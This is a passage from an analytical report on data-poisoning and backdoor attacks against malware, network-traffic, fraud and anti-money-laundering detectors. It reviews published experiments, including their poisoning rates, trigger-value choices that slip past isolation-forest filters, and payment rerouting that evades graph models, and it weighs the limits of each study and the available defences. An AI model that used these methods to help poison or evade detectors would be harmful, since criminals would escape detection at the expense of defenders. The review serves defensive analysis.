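The number of flipped labels an attack needs depends on how the model generalises. *Fragile Giants* (2024) considers a learner that splits the data into subgroups and gives each one its majority label. Flipping more than half the labels in a subgroup reverses the learner's answer for the whole subgroup. If a set of a million payments includes 40 known cases of the gather-scatter pattern, 21 flips would be enough, a poisoning rate of 0.0021%. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proves a similar result for added examples. When *n* examples come from *k* subgroups, an attack that adds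 at most *n*/*k* examples can, more often than not, change what any such learner produces. Diverse data has many subgroups, so a smaller attack is enough.

Most practical models share information between subgroups, so this is close to a worst case. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* found that some subgroups were hard to attack, and that none fell to zero accuracy, even with twice as many poisoned examples as the subgroup had of its own.

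When a class is rare, damage to it is also hard to see in overall accuracy. Dahme (2026), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, points out that if an attack affects only one class, overall accuracy cannot fall by more than that class's share of the data. If laundering makes up one in a thousand cases, the largest possible fall is 0.1 percentage points. Dahme trained a model to recognise vehicles by sound, with 48 trucks relabelled as cars. These were 0.5% of the data but about 26% of the trucks. The model then mistook 96% of test trucks for cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

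The arithmetic is more reliable than the experiment. Trucks were 2.7% of the recordings, so missing nearly all of them should have lowered accuracy by more than two percentage points if the clean model had recognised them. Since accuracy did not change, the clean model may have recognised few trucks. Dahme also accepts that the small number of trucks partly explains the high success rate.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, provide better evidence that imbalance helps the attacker. They planted backdoors in image classifiers by adding a trigger to images from the rarer classes and relabelling them as the most common class. With the number of poisoned images held constant, the attack succeeded more often as the classes became more unequal in size, up to a ratio of 200 to 1. They tested only images, so the result may not carry over to payments, but a model that already favours the common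 answer should be easier to push towards it in either setting.

### Why a backdoor can leave accuracy unchanged

Suppose a detector calculates a file's score as

0.6*a* + 0.4*b* + *wm*

where *a* and *b* are useful features, and *m* is 1 if the file carries the trigger and 0 if it does not. For ordinary files *m* is 0, so the weight *w* has no effect. The training program can fit the attacker's examples, ransomware with the trigger and the label "benign", by setting *w* to −1, which lowers the score of such a file from 0.9 to −0.1. Every other file keeps its old score, so accuracy on an ordinary test set stays the same.

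Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, describe a backdoor attack as "learning two classifiers in one". They define a model's memorisation capacity as the number of irrelevant sets of inputs it can label arbitrarily without changing its behaviour on ordinary data. A backdoor cannot succeed without this capacity, and they prove that some learning problems have none. Consistent with this, *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) finds that an arbitrarily small trigger can be enough if ordinary data leaves some directions in the feature space entirely unused.

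In Manoj and Blum's main example, the number of poisoned files an attacker needs does not grow with the training set, so collecting more clean data would not help. If 200 were enough to poison a training set of 10,000, they would also be enough for 10 million, where they would make up 0.002% of the data instead of about 2%.

This result applies only loosely to crime detection. It assumes that some model in the class can label every ordinary case correctly, which is unlikely when a SAR records only a suspicion. It also assumes that each label covers at least 2% of the data, and laundering makes up far less than that. The attacker must also supply false labels, which outsiders who submit malware usually can't do.

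Experiments on small image sets support the basic argument. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, poisoned 5 to 20% of the training images for three standard models. Their backdoors had attack success rates of 97 to 100%, while accuracy on clean images fell by at most 3.3 percentage points and usually by less than one. Randomly flipping 20% of the labels lowered one of the same models' accuracy by 7 points. These poisoning rates are much higher than an outsider could expect to reach in a large threat feed.

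A backdoor in a rare class may not stay hidden. When Dahme added a trigger to the relabelled truck recordings, the model mistook 95% of test trucks for cars, whether or not their recordings contained the trigger. Relabelling had already damaged the whole class, so the trigger had no further effect. An agency would notice such a failure if it measured recall for the rare class on test cases with reliable labels, but not if it measured only overall accuracy.

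### How well the assumptions hold

Many of these results assume an attacker who knows the model. Biggio and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the training data. They call this "generally, an unrealistic assumption" but defend it as a worst case, and suggest that a real attacker could substitute similar data. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) objects that earlier studies gave attackers far more leverage than some realistic scenarios allow.

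The assumption is more reasonable for network traffic. Kloft and Laskov argue that an attacker who can observe the traffic to a server can collect roughly the data its detector learns from. A launderer cannot observe other customers' payments in this way. Backdoors may need less knowledge. Manoj and Blum prove that in a linear model with enough unused features, a random trigger will probably work even if the attacker does not know what ordinary data looks like.

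Poisoned examples also have to get past the engineers' checks. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues observe that making the examples less conspicuous weakens each one, so the attacker needs more of them. They consider this little extra work when the data comes from many identical sensors with the same security flaw. It may also be little extra work for someone who submits files to a threat feed, but a launderer has to make real payments through real accounts.

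An attacker who knows the ideal feature values still has to build a file or payment that produces them. Kloft and Laskov faced this problem with web requests, where finding the text that best matches a given set of features is computationally very hard. They joined pieces of existing requests instead, and the centre moved at about half the theoretical speed. This also made the requests much longer, which could draw attention.

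Finally, the effect of bad data depends on how often the model updates. The journal version of *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* assumes that the detector starts from clean data, keeps its radius fixed and updates after every point it accepts. Retraining in batches gives the attacker fewer opportunities and gives engineers time to inspect the data. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, describes an experiment on artificial data in which an attacker added a few bad examples before each retraining. The error rate was 0.73% after ten rounds and 30% after fifteen. Fifteen rounds take about two weeks if engineers retrain every night and almost four years if they retrain every quarter.

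The shift also shrinks once the attacker stops. In the detector that discards old data, each later honest point removes a thousandth of the remaining shift, so about 37% of the original shift is left after 1,000 honest points, provided that the detector accepts them all. Keeping all old data makes the detector harder to poison but also slows its recovery, so about 73% of a one-radius shift would remain after the same 1,000 points.

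## Experiments on malware and network detectors

In laboratory tests, researchers have altered 1% or less of a malware detector's training data and made the detector miss most of the malware that carried their trigger. Accuracy on ordinary files barely changed, as the theory predicts. Attacks succeeded most often when the attackers knew the model and could set a file's features almost freely. One attack by people who knew less and could change fewer features got only about a tenth of the malware through. Every poisoned detector in these tests was a research model, so the results apply only indirectly to the products that agencies buy.

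### Flipping labels at random

The simplest attack is to change labels in the training data, which requires no knowledge of the model. Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2023), in *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector*, trained eight standard classifiers on 54 features of 216,352 Windows files, about 65% of them malware. They then retrained the classifiers with 10% of the training labels in each class flipped, and again with 20%. The most accurate detector, which labels a file according to the most similar files in the training data, fell from 97.4% accuracy on test files to 86.6% with 10% flipped and 82.2% with 20%. Logistic regression fell from 92.3% to 83.3% and then 77.6%.

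The other results are erratic. Aryal and colleagues conclude that all eight detectors got worse, but the accuracy of their small neural network rose from 71.9% to 83.3% after the first round of flips. The support vector machine dropped from 92.0% to 67.0%, then recovered to 75.4% when they doubled the poisoning. Some of the detectors hardly worked even on clean data. The decision tree classified nearly every training file correctly but only 60% of the test files, a lower score than it would have gotten by labeling every file as malware.

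Results from the two detectors that behaved consistently suggest that random label flips on this scale lower a good detector's accuracy by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points. An attacker would have to change more than 18,000 labels to achieve that, and the operator would see the loss in any ordinary accuracy test.

### Hiding one piece of malware

Most of the other malware experiments use EMBER, a public data set of features taken from Windows programs. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) reports that the original release covered 1.1 million files and that its successor, EMBER2024, covers 3.2 million labelled files collected between September 2023 and December 2024. The EMBER 2018 version has 600,000 labelled training examples and 200,000 test examples, half of them malicious. It describes each file with 2,381 numbers representing properties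 such as its size, the functions it imports and how often each byte value occurs. EMBER's creators also published a detector that combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

EMBER contains features and not the programs themselves, so a researcher can enter values that no working program would produce.

In *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers*, Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) used EMBER to test whether an attacker could hide one malicious file while the detector still caught the rest of its family. They picked harmless programs that resembled the target, added the same inert material to those programs and to the malware, and left every label correct. The attacker did not need access to the model. They tested this on 23,400 files, 100 from each of 234 malware families. Poisoning about 4% of the training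 data cut the detection rate to 50%. Cutting it to zero took 8.7% on average for the tree-based detector and 7.5% for a neural network. Overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

Hiding one file this way takes a lot of work. In EMBER, 7.5% of the training data is 45,000 files, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that a fully successful attack on a real security company would take a few million files. They think a large company or a state could manage it. Attacking a whole malware family at once took less poison to start working. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the tree-based detector's detection rate for a known family fell from 95% to 47%. But that attack also lowered overall accuracy by three percentage points, and Shapira and colleagues detected nearly all such attacks by retesting each family after retraining.

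Evasion is usually easier than poisoning for hiding a single file. Košťál and Jureček ran automated tools that alter malware while trying to keep it working. Of the malware that a clean EMBER detector recognised, the tools turned 98% in one collection and 92% in another into versions that it passed. An attacker with such tools does not need to touch the training data, but poisoning becomes more attractive when one effort can protect many files, including some not yet written.

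### Backdoors through threat feeds

A backdoor offers reusable protection from detection. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) argues that threat feeds give outsiders a natural way to plant one. Security companies need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files and get many of them from platforms where anyone can submit a program. In the paper's clean-label attack, the attacker submits only harmless programs that carry the trigger.

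The researchers tested the attack on an earlier version of EMBER by adding the trigger to 6,000 benign training files, 1% of the total. They chose the trigger using a standard method for explaining a model's decisions, which estimates how much each feature raises or lowers a score. The results for the tree-based detector depended heavily on what the attacker knew and could change.

| Attacker's position | Malware with the trigger that the poisoned detector passed |
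|---|---|
| Knows the model and the data, can set any feature | More than 97% |
| Has no access to the model, can set any feature | About 82% |
| Can query the model, can set 17 features | About 55% |
| Has no access to the model, can set 17 features | About 45% |
| Has no access to the model, holds a fifth of the data, can set 17 features, uses a less conspicuous trigger | About 11% |

The 17 features are those, out of 2,351, that Severi and colleagues could change independently in real Windows programs. The last three rows therefore describe a criminal's position much better than the first two. The weakest attacker could partly make up for these handicaps by poisoning more data, and reached about 40% by poisoning 4% of it. Shapira and colleagues object that this attack works well only when the attacker can set features at will, and the table largely supports them. But even the 45% would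 be useful to a criminal who sends out thousands of files, if the products in use behaved like this detector.

Severi and colleagues also altered real programs, which few of the later studies did. They tried to add the triggers to 100 harmless and 100 malicious files and ran the results in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records what a program does. They could not add the triggers to some files, mostly because those files were already too large. All the altered harmless programs kept their benign label, but only 61 to 66% of the altered malware still behaved maliciously. Severi and colleagues estimate that an attacker could use up to 75% of the harmless files in a feed and 47% of the malicious ones. An attacker who writes their own malware could presumably do better by designing it around the trigger.

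The method also worked on other kinds of file. With 1.5% of its training data poisoned, a PDF malware detector missed about 79% of the malicious files that carried the trigger. An Android malware detector missed 57% with 2% of its training data poisoned.

### Protecting one malware family

A backdoor that works for any malware also protects the attacker's competitors, and it leaves a larger trace in the model. In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) designed a trigger that works only when combined with traits shared by the attacker's own malware family. They tested it on a neural network detector, using 149,534 Android apps from 2015 and 2016, about a tenth of them malware. The poisoning rate was 0.1%, or about 100 apps.

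Across ten malware families, the poisoned detector let through between 74 and 98% of the chosen family's malware when that malware carried the trigger. The same trigger also got between 9 and 66% of other malware through. It was least selective for families that closely resembled the rest of the malware. The detector's results on ordinary apps did not change.

Yang and colleagues then tested the attack on three of the ten families after removing some of the attacker's advantages. When the attacker held only a tenth of the training data, the attack succeeded 95% of the time for one family, 75% for another and 49% for the third. It made little difference if the attacker guessed the size of the neural network wrongly. The attack also succeeded at least 88% of the time when the detector was given about two thirds of the family's existing samples, correctly labelled as malware. This matters for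 ransomware because security companies normally hold samples from any gang that has been active for a while.

The attack's success rate was still 79 to 93% when the researchers built triggers from code found in benign apps and counted the unwanted features that such code brings with it. This is better evidence than a test in which they set features freely. However, they split the apps at random to keep changes in malware over time out of the results, so the detector trained on apps from the same months as the test apps. A real attacker has to poison the data months before releasing the malware, and the trigger may no longer suit that malware.

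### Trigger values and filters

An operator who suspects poisoning can try sanitisation, which removes suspicious examples from the training data. Severi and colleagues tested a filter called an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random and flags examples that are separated from the rest after unusually few splits. When the trigger used conspicuous values, the filter found all 6,000 poisoned files, and retraining raised the share of malware with the trigger that the tree-based detector caught from 56% to 99%. When the trigger copied combinations of values that are common in harmless programs, the filter found only 204 of the 6,000, but even without filtering, that trigger got only 17% of the malware past the detector. In 2020, it therefore seemed that an attacker had to choose between an effective trigger and one that was hard to find.

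Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, found that the choice is less stark. They kept the trigger's features fixed and compared eight ways of choosing the values, at a poisoning rate of 1%. They trained tree-based detectors on 120,000 files from EMBER 2018 and on 208,000 Windows programs from EMBER2024. Their success rate counts only malware that a clean detector still catches with the trigger in place, so it excludes simple evasion.

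They also compared poisoning harmless files chosen at random with poisoning the harmless files that most resembled malware. The table gives the mean of three runs for three of the eight strategies. The last column is the share of poisoned files that an isolation forest found when the attacker used files resembling malware.

| Data | Values in the trigger | Success, random files | Success, files resembling malware | Poison found |
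|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER 2018 | Rare values | 78% | 98% | 100% |
| EMBER 2018 | Combinations common in harmless files | 47% | 87% | 0% |
| EMBER 2018 | Values near the top of the usual range | 46% | 94% | 6% |
| EMBER2024 | Rare values | 16% | 99% | 100% |
| EMBER2024 | Combinations common in harmless files | 7% | 72% | 3% |
| EMBER2024 | Values near the top of the usual range | 10% | 93% | 29% |

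Attacks that used rare values were the most successful, but the isolation forest filter found every poisoned file. Common combinations got 87% of the malware past the EMBER 2018 detector, and the filter found none of the poison. A strategy that combined several criteria got 99% of the malware past the EMBER2024 detector, and the filter found only 10% of the poison. Utomo and colleagues also tried two other filters, which found less of the conspicuous poison than the isolation forest did, but one of them found 26 to 44% of the poison from two of the stealthier strategies.

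On EMBER2024, all eight strategies succeeded only 3 to 17% of the time with random files. With files that resembled malware, the success rate was 67 to 99%. Such files lie close to the boundary between the two classes, where a small amount of poison has more influence on the model. Because the attacker chooses which files to submit, the low rates with random files don't show that newer data is safer.

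The study has several limits. Utomo and colleagues worked only with features and altered no real programs. Their attacker chose the trigger using the original training data and a clean model trained on it, which is far more than an outsider would have. The results also varied between runs, and the 72% in the table has a standard deviation of more than 17 points. Utomo and colleagues report how much of the poison each filter found, but not whether the attack still worked after the operator removed it. This matters little where the filter found all or none of the poison, but where it found 29%, it is unclear whether the attack would still work. They also told the filter to expect 2% of the data to be abnormal, a figure a real operator would have to guess.

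### When the labels are wrong

Clean-label attacks assume that antivirus engines label every file correctly. Košťál and Jureček tested what happens when the engines make mistakes. They took the malware that their tools had altered to evade detection, added some of it to a detector's training data, and labelled part or all of what they added "benign", as a security company might if the malware had also fooled its labelling system. They used the same type of detector as EMBER's but trained it on a different collection with 17 malware families.

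The detector missed 26.1% of the altered malware before the poisoning and 92.8% when mislabelled files made up 0.5% of the training data. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed at 0.996 on ordinary files.

The jump from 26.1 to 92.8% probably overstates the danger. Košťál and Jureček warn that the files in this collection were too alike, so the detector had learned to recognise those families instead of malware in general. It caught only 28% of the malware in their second, more varied collection. A detector trained on that second collection was more realistic, but it missed 72.9% of the altered malware before any poisoning, which left much less room for poisoning to raise that rate.

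They also varied the share of added files with false labels. In the first collection, the detector generally improved when at most 10% of the labels were false, because it learned to recognise altered malware from the correctly labelled files. It got worse when 20% or more were false. A security company can therefore tolerate a small share of labelling errors on such files.

How often such errors occur depends on how the company assigns labels. *Jigsaw Puzzle* used VirusTotal, a service that scans submitted files with about 70 antivirus engines. It counted an app as benign only if no engine had flagged it, and discarded apps that one, two or three engines had flagged. Under such a rule, altered malware gets a benign label only if it fools every engine. Košťál and Jureček found that some engines were easy to fool but most of the leading ones resisted well. A company that copied its labels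 from a single weak engine would be much more exposed to these errors.

### Network traffic

Network detectors are harder to poison in one respect, because an attacker has to generate traffic that ends up in the training data and cannot just upload a file. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of attack on public recordings of network traffic. The main data set contains about 9 million connections from a university network, some from computers in a botnet, a group of hijacked machines under one controller. The detectors classified each internal computer using summaries of its traffic over 30 seconds, such as how many connections it made and how many bytes it sent.

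The attacker could only add connections, not change or delete existing ones, and had no control over the labels. They used a separate sample of similar traffic to choose a short series of connections as the trigger. Adding this series to 0.1% of the training examples was enough to get up to 70% of the botnet traffic past a tree-based detector. At 1%, success reached 95%. A neural network was generally harder to evade. Querying the detector gave the attacker no clear advantage over working from their own sample. On clean traffic, the F1 score changed by less than 0.04 on average.

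The attack was much weaker when Severi and colleagues replaced the detector's hand-made summaries with features from an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the attack's success rate was only 7%, even though the trigger made up 50 of the 100 connections in each poisoned example. The success rate rose to 41% at a poisoning rate of 5%, and to 63% at 10%.

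These attacks would be difficult to carry out on a federal network. The detectors in the study grouped traffic by internal computer, so an attacker would need to create traffic to or from a computer the defenders believed was clean. An intruder who already controlled such a computer could do that, but most outsiders could not. Some connections also depend on earlier ones, and the researchers acknowledge that their method for generating less conspicuous triggers might produce connections that could not occur in practice. The amount of data needed is another obstacle, since 0.1% of even one terabyte of CISA's logs is a gigabyte.

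CISA's anomaly detector learns without labels, so an attacker can't teach it to associate a trigger with a "benign" label. Kloft and Laskov's calculations are a better guide to its weaknesses than the 70% success rate.

### Drift detectors

Some researchers add a drift detector, a second model that flags files unlike those in the malware detector's training data, which shows when the malware detector is going out of date. Analysts inspect the flagged files, correct any wrong labels and add the files to the next round of training. Malware then evades detection only if the malware detector classifies it as harmless and the drift detector doesn't flag it.

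*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tested attacks on both models together. The experiments used one set of Windows files and one of Android apps, and assumed that analysts could inspect the 500 most unusual files each month. The attacker knew a random 10% of the training files and built substitute models from them. All the poisoned files were harmless programs with correct labels. For the Windows files, the attacker could change only 17 of the 2,381 features.

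More poison sometimes made the attack less successful, the opposite of what happened in most other experiments. This happened because the drift detectors relied on an autoencoder, which places similar files close together but must also reconstruct each file accurately. As the number of poisoned files grew, there was not enough room near the centre of the benign group to tell them apart, so the autoencoder moved files with the trigger further out. Malware with the trigger then looked unusual, and the drift detector sent it to an analyst. The effect was strongest for the Android apps, which had many more features.

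The drift detector is not a dependable defence, because an attacker who knew about it could use less poison or choose a different trigger. To isolate the effect of poisoning, Yang and colleagues also added only the attacker's files to the new training data, whereas a real update would include many unpoisoned files. Still, the result shows that an attack designed for one model can fail when a second model is also in use, even if the second has a different purpose.

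### Ransomware behaviour

Only one of these studies, by Shapira and colleagues, tested named ransomware. They obtained several real copies of WannaCry and confirmed that their clean detectors recognised them. They then poisoned 8% of the training data and added the trigger to the copies. The poisoned detectors classified all of them as benign, and overall accuracy fell by no more than half a percentage point. But these detectors examined the files without running them, so they did not observe WannaCry encrypting documents, the behaviour that distinguishes it from other malware such as password stealers.

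None of the eight studies tested poisoning on a detector that identifies ransomware by its behaviour, such as rapidly opening, encrypting and renaming thousands of files. Whether anyone has published such a test is unconfirmed.

The results for detectors that examine files before they run should carry over fairly well to ransomware, because ransomware arrives as a program like any other malware and the attacks did not depend on what the malware did once it ran. The poisoning rates are less certain to carry over, because they varied widely with the data, the features and the malware family.

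The implications of these experiments for detectors that watch behaviour are less clear. A model trained on labelled recordings of running programs could in principle learn a backdoor, since it learns from examples like any other model. An attacker would need to submit harmless programs that performed some distinctive action when run, and then make the ransomware perform the same action. But the model would also have to learn to treat that action as stronger evidence than the encryption of thousands of files. An attacker can change many features of a program's file without affecting what the program does, but ransomware has to encrypt files to be of any use, though it can do so more slowly or spread the encryption out.

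The seven years needed in the office-computer example suggest that behavioural detectors that do not learn from labels may be even harder to poison. A fixed rule that stops any program after it encrypts a certain number of files has no training data to poison. Poisoning therefore seems a greater threat to the model that judges whether a file is ransomware before it runs than to the part of the product that responds when encryption starts.

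### Layered products

Commercial endpoint protection usually combines several of these methods. It may compare a file with known malware, score it with a model, watch what it does when it runs and let staff investigate alerts. The experiments mostly poisoned a single model and measured how many files it passed, which gives the chance of getting past one layer. If a poisoned model passes 98% of the malware with the trigger, and a behavioural layer independently stops 70% of the malware that the model passed, about 29% gets through both.

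The 70% figure is invented, because none of the studies measured it. The sandbox test by Severi and colleagues suggests that a second layer would help. Most of the altered malware still behaved maliciously when it ran, so the trigger did not hide this behaviour from a system monitoring for it. However, the layers may not be independent. If a vendor trains two of its models on the same threat feed, the same poisoned files could weaken both.

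The experiments also retrained each detector only once after the poisoning and tested it immediately. A vendor updates its models repeatedly, adds files it has vetted and may remove near-duplicates, which could dilute or discard the poison. It also keeps its features secret, whereas nearly all the attacks relied on knowing them. It is also unclear whether an attack's success depends more on the poisoning rate or on the number of poisoned files. If the rate matters more, an attacker who needs 1% of a 100-million-file training set has to supply a million files. Far fewer might be enough if the number matters more, as in Manoj and Blum's main example. The experiments do not resolve this, because they did not repeat the same attack on training sets of very different sizes.

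Evasion research gives a rough idea of how much research models and commercial products can differ. Košťál and Jureček cite one attack tool that evaded the EMBER detector 54% of the time but commercial products on VirusTotal only about 2% of the time. They also cite another that evaded EMBER 99% of the time and two commercial products 93% and 99% of the time. A high success rate against EMBER is a poor predictor of success against a product, and no such comparison exists for poisoning. An outsider could not make one without poisoning a live product, but a vendor could poison a copy of its own training data and test the complete product.

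## Experiments on money-laundering and fraud detectors

There is much less evidence about poisoning money-laundering detectors than malware detectors. It is unconfirmed whether anyone has published an experiment that corrupts a money-laundering detector's training data and then measures how much laundering it misses. In a June 2026 survey of attacks on financial AI, Zeng and colleagues describe eight data-poisoning studies in detail. Those studies used stock and gas prices, insurance claims, photographs, text, records of cloud services and artificial data points, but none used payments that included laundering. The nearest evidence comes from attacks that reroute payments without changing the training data, and from poisoning experiments on fraud detectors and other models.

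### Why researchers use synthetic payments

Privacy law and commercial secrecy keep banks from sharing transaction records on a large scale. *TransXion* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that even anonymised records often lack reliable labels, because much laundering remains undiscovered. Researchers can't count a detector's misses without knowing which payments were laundering, and even the banks don't know that. In the best-known public set of Bitcoin transactions, only a minority are labelled. Tian, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Collaborative Anti-Money Laundering Among Financial Institutions*, assembled 300 million real transactions from the Chinese payment platform Alipay and E-Commerce Bank, but used them to match payment patterns, not to train a detector.

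Most researchers therefore use synthetic data. One of the most widely used sets is IBM's AMLWorld, which Altman and colleagues created by simulating honest and criminal customers at many banks. Its small versions contain 5 to 7 million transactions and its medium versions about 31 million, and each size comes with a higher or a lower rate of laundering. Because the simulation creates the laundering, every label is correct, and researchers can count every laundering transaction a detector misses. But the data lacks the false labels that make real data hard to learn from.

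Chen and colleagues argue that such data can make detectors look more robust than they are. Simulators usually insert laundering by copying a limited set of templates, such as a loop of payments or a fan of transfers into one account, so a detector can score well by memorising the templates. Chen and colleagues built a synthetic set, TransXion, with 3 million transactions among 50,000 people and businesses. They gave each customer a profile and varied the laundering patterns instead of copying templates. They then trained the same detectors on TransXion and three older sets. The table shows the results for Multi-GIN, a model that scores each payment using the payments around it.

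| Synthetic data set | AUC | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| SAML-D | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| AMLSim | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| AMLWorld (IBM) | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| TransXion | 0.97 | 0.29 |

On TransXion, PR-AUC was less than half of its value on IBM's data, a difference that AUC hardly shows.

TransXion was designed to be harder, so low scores on it don't prove that it resembles a real bank. One of the tree-based detectors had an AUC of 0.41, worse than random guessing, which suggests that some of the low scores come from a badly fitted model. A more convincing test kept IBM's data and changed only the laundering. A program added intermediaries, merged or split accounts, and adjusted amounts and times, using another detector's scores to choose the edits. Multi-GIN's PR-AUC fell from 0.64 to 0.51. It fell to 0.43 when the program used a tree-based detector's scores instead, so an attacker may not need a copy of the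 model they want to deceive.

Synthetic data could make poisoning look either less or more effective than it would be on real data. A detector trained on an obvious laundering pattern may resist a few false labels that would mislead it about a subtler one. But a real bank's data already contains many false labels, so adding a few might change less than it would in a perfectly labelled synthetic set.

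### How a graph neural network scores a payment

Many recent detectors, including Multi-GIN, are graph neural networks. They treat each account as a point and each payment as an arrow between two points. This suits laundering detection because, as *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) notes, patterns such as gather-scatter exist only across several accounts.

The network describes each account with a list of numbers and updates the list in rounds. In each round, every payment carries a message to the account that receives it. The message combines the sender's numbers with the payment's own features, such as its amount and time. In simplified form, the receiving account's new numbers are

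*h*′ = *N*((1 + ε)*h* + Σ*m*)

where *h* is the account's old list, Σ*m* is the sum of the incoming messages, ε is a learned weight, and *N* is a small neural network. Multi-GIN also sends messages backwards, from receiver to sender. After the last round, it scores each payment from the numbers of the two accounts and the payment's own features.

In the earlier example of the import firm, each transfer looks ordinary by itself. After one round, the firm's numbers reflect all twelve incoming transfers and all four outgoing ones, which raises the score of every payment to or from the firm. After two rounds, they also reflect what the firm's partners did with other accounts.

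A payment's score therefore depends heavily on who receives it. *SALT-GNN* (2026) describes a payment as inheriting its receiver's context, and notes that a suspicious payment is easier to isolate when the receiving account has little other traffic. If the import firm's owners sent six of the twelve transfers to other accounts they controlled, the firm's sum would shrink, and the scores of the remaining six might fall too.

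### Rerouting criminals' own payments

Researchers at Delft University of Technology measured how much such rerouting helps. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026) attacked a version of Multi-GIN that they had trained on the earlier part of IBM's data and tested on the later part. Previous attacks on graph models assumed at most one link between two accounts. That assumption is a poor fit for banking, since more than 91% of transactions in IBM's data run between accounts that pay each other repeatedly. Heijmans and colleagues rewrote the model's calculations so that an attack could redirect each payment separately.

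The attacker could change only the receiver of a laundering payment, and only to another criminal account. It could not add or remove payments. An optimisation program searched for the changes that would most reduce the detector's performance. It then sampled 50 versions of the rerouted payments, and the researchers kept the version that gave the detector the lowest PR-AUC. For comparison, they also rerouted the same number of payments at random.

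Rerouting half of the laundering payments cut PR-AUC by up to a fifth of its original value, for instance from 0.60 to 0.48. Random rerouting did much less damage. When the attacker rerouted at most 5% of the laundering payments, PR-AUC fell by less than 5%. In the data set with more crime, the test period contained 1,611 laundering payments, so 5% is about 80 payments and half is about 800.

The damage also depended on the model and the data. Rerouting half of the payments cut the PR-AUC of a related model, Multi-PNA, by only about 3% in the data set with more crime, hardly more than random rerouting did. In the data set with less crime, it cut PR-AUC by about 24%, compared with 4% for random rerouting.

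Heijmans and colleagues also tried a defence called adversarial training, in which they continued training the detector on payment data where the attack had rerouted 20% of the laundering but the labels were still correct. Even when the attacker rerouted half of the laundering payments in the test period, PR-AUC then fell only about as much as it had for the original detector under random rerouting. Performance on unaltered payments changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. The defence recovered less on small artificial networks in which the model had to recognise 11 payment patterns. There, rerouting 10% of all payments lowered average PR-AUC from 99% to 80%, and adversarial training brought it back to about 88%.

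In that test, some patterns were much easier to hide than others. The detection score for loops of five or six accounts fell from near-perfect to below 60%, while the score for scatter-gather, in which one account spreads money that another collects, stayed much closer to its original level. The attacker could also keep the number of two- and three-account loops nearly constant, so that a simple count would not reveal the changes. This reduced the attack's effectiveness by less than one percentage point.

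These results are closer to a worst case than to what a gang could do. The attacker knew the trained model, every transaction and every label. "Criminal accounts" meant all accounts that had ever sent or received a laundering payment. This is equivalent to every gang in the data cooperating, and it includes anyone they paid. A single gang would have far fewer accounts to choose from. However, real launderers can change not only receivers but also amounts and dates, which the study held fixed. Heijmans and colleagues also tested only one trained model for each combination of model type and data set, so their error ranges don't show how much the results would vary with retraining.

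### When evasion becomes poisoning

The Delft attack is an evasion attack, so the rerouted payments change only the detector's scores for that period. Several things would have to happen for the same payments to poison a later version of the detector.

The bank would have to retrain the detector on that period's payments, with the rerouted payments recorded as legitimate. They would be recorded that way if the detector raised no alert, or if an investigator closed the alert and no later information from the police or another bank corrected the label. Enough of these payments would also be needed to outweigh the correctly labelled examples that resemble them. Finally, the launderers would have to keep using a similar pattern. If they changed methods every few months, the model would have learned to overlook a pattern they no longer used.

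Whether altered examples strengthen or weaken a detector depends on how they are labeled. In adversarial training, the rerouted payments are labeled "laundering", which makes the detector harder to evade. Labeling the same payments "legitimate" would train it to miss the pattern. Košťál and Jureček saw both effects with altered malware, which improved their detector when nearly all the labels were correct and harmed it when a fifth or more were false.

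The quantities are plausible. IBM's smaller data set with more crime contains about 5,200 laundering payments among 5.1 million. If the detector missed a fifth of them and they were labeled legitimate in the next training set, the poisoning rate would be only 0.02%, but a fifth of all the laundering would be mislabeled. Heijmans and colleagues did not test this, although their method and IBM's data would allow it. A researcher could relabel as legitimate the rerouted payments that the detector missed, retrain the model and measure recall on the next period.

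### Flipped labels in fraud data

The closest published poisoning results come from fraud detection. Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on one million insurance claims. After they flipped 5% of the labels, recall fell from 88% to 47% and precision from 79% to 38%. The share of legitimate claims the model wrongly flagged rose from 0.5% to 2.8%.

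These numbers are inconsistent, so they are not reliable enough to show how large the effect is. If the poisoned model wrongly flags only 2.8% of legitimate claims, its reported accuracy of 74.5% would require about 45% of the test claims to be fraudulent, but its reported precision implies that about 3.5% are. The clean model's figures are also inconsistent, with one implying 2% fraud and another 20%.

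Kure and colleagues are also unclear about which labels they flipped. They write in one place that they flipped 5% of both fraudulent and legitimate labels, and in another that they flipped 5% of the fraud labels. The difference is very large when fraud is rare. If 20,000 of the million claims were fraudulent, flipping 5% of those would hide 1,000 frauds, which should do a random forest little harm. Also flipping 5% of the legitimate claims would add 49,000 false frauds to the 19,000 true ones left, so most of the model's examples of fraud would be wrong. An attacker who wanted to hide fraud would have no reason to flip legitimate labels, but one who wanted to sabotage the detector might.

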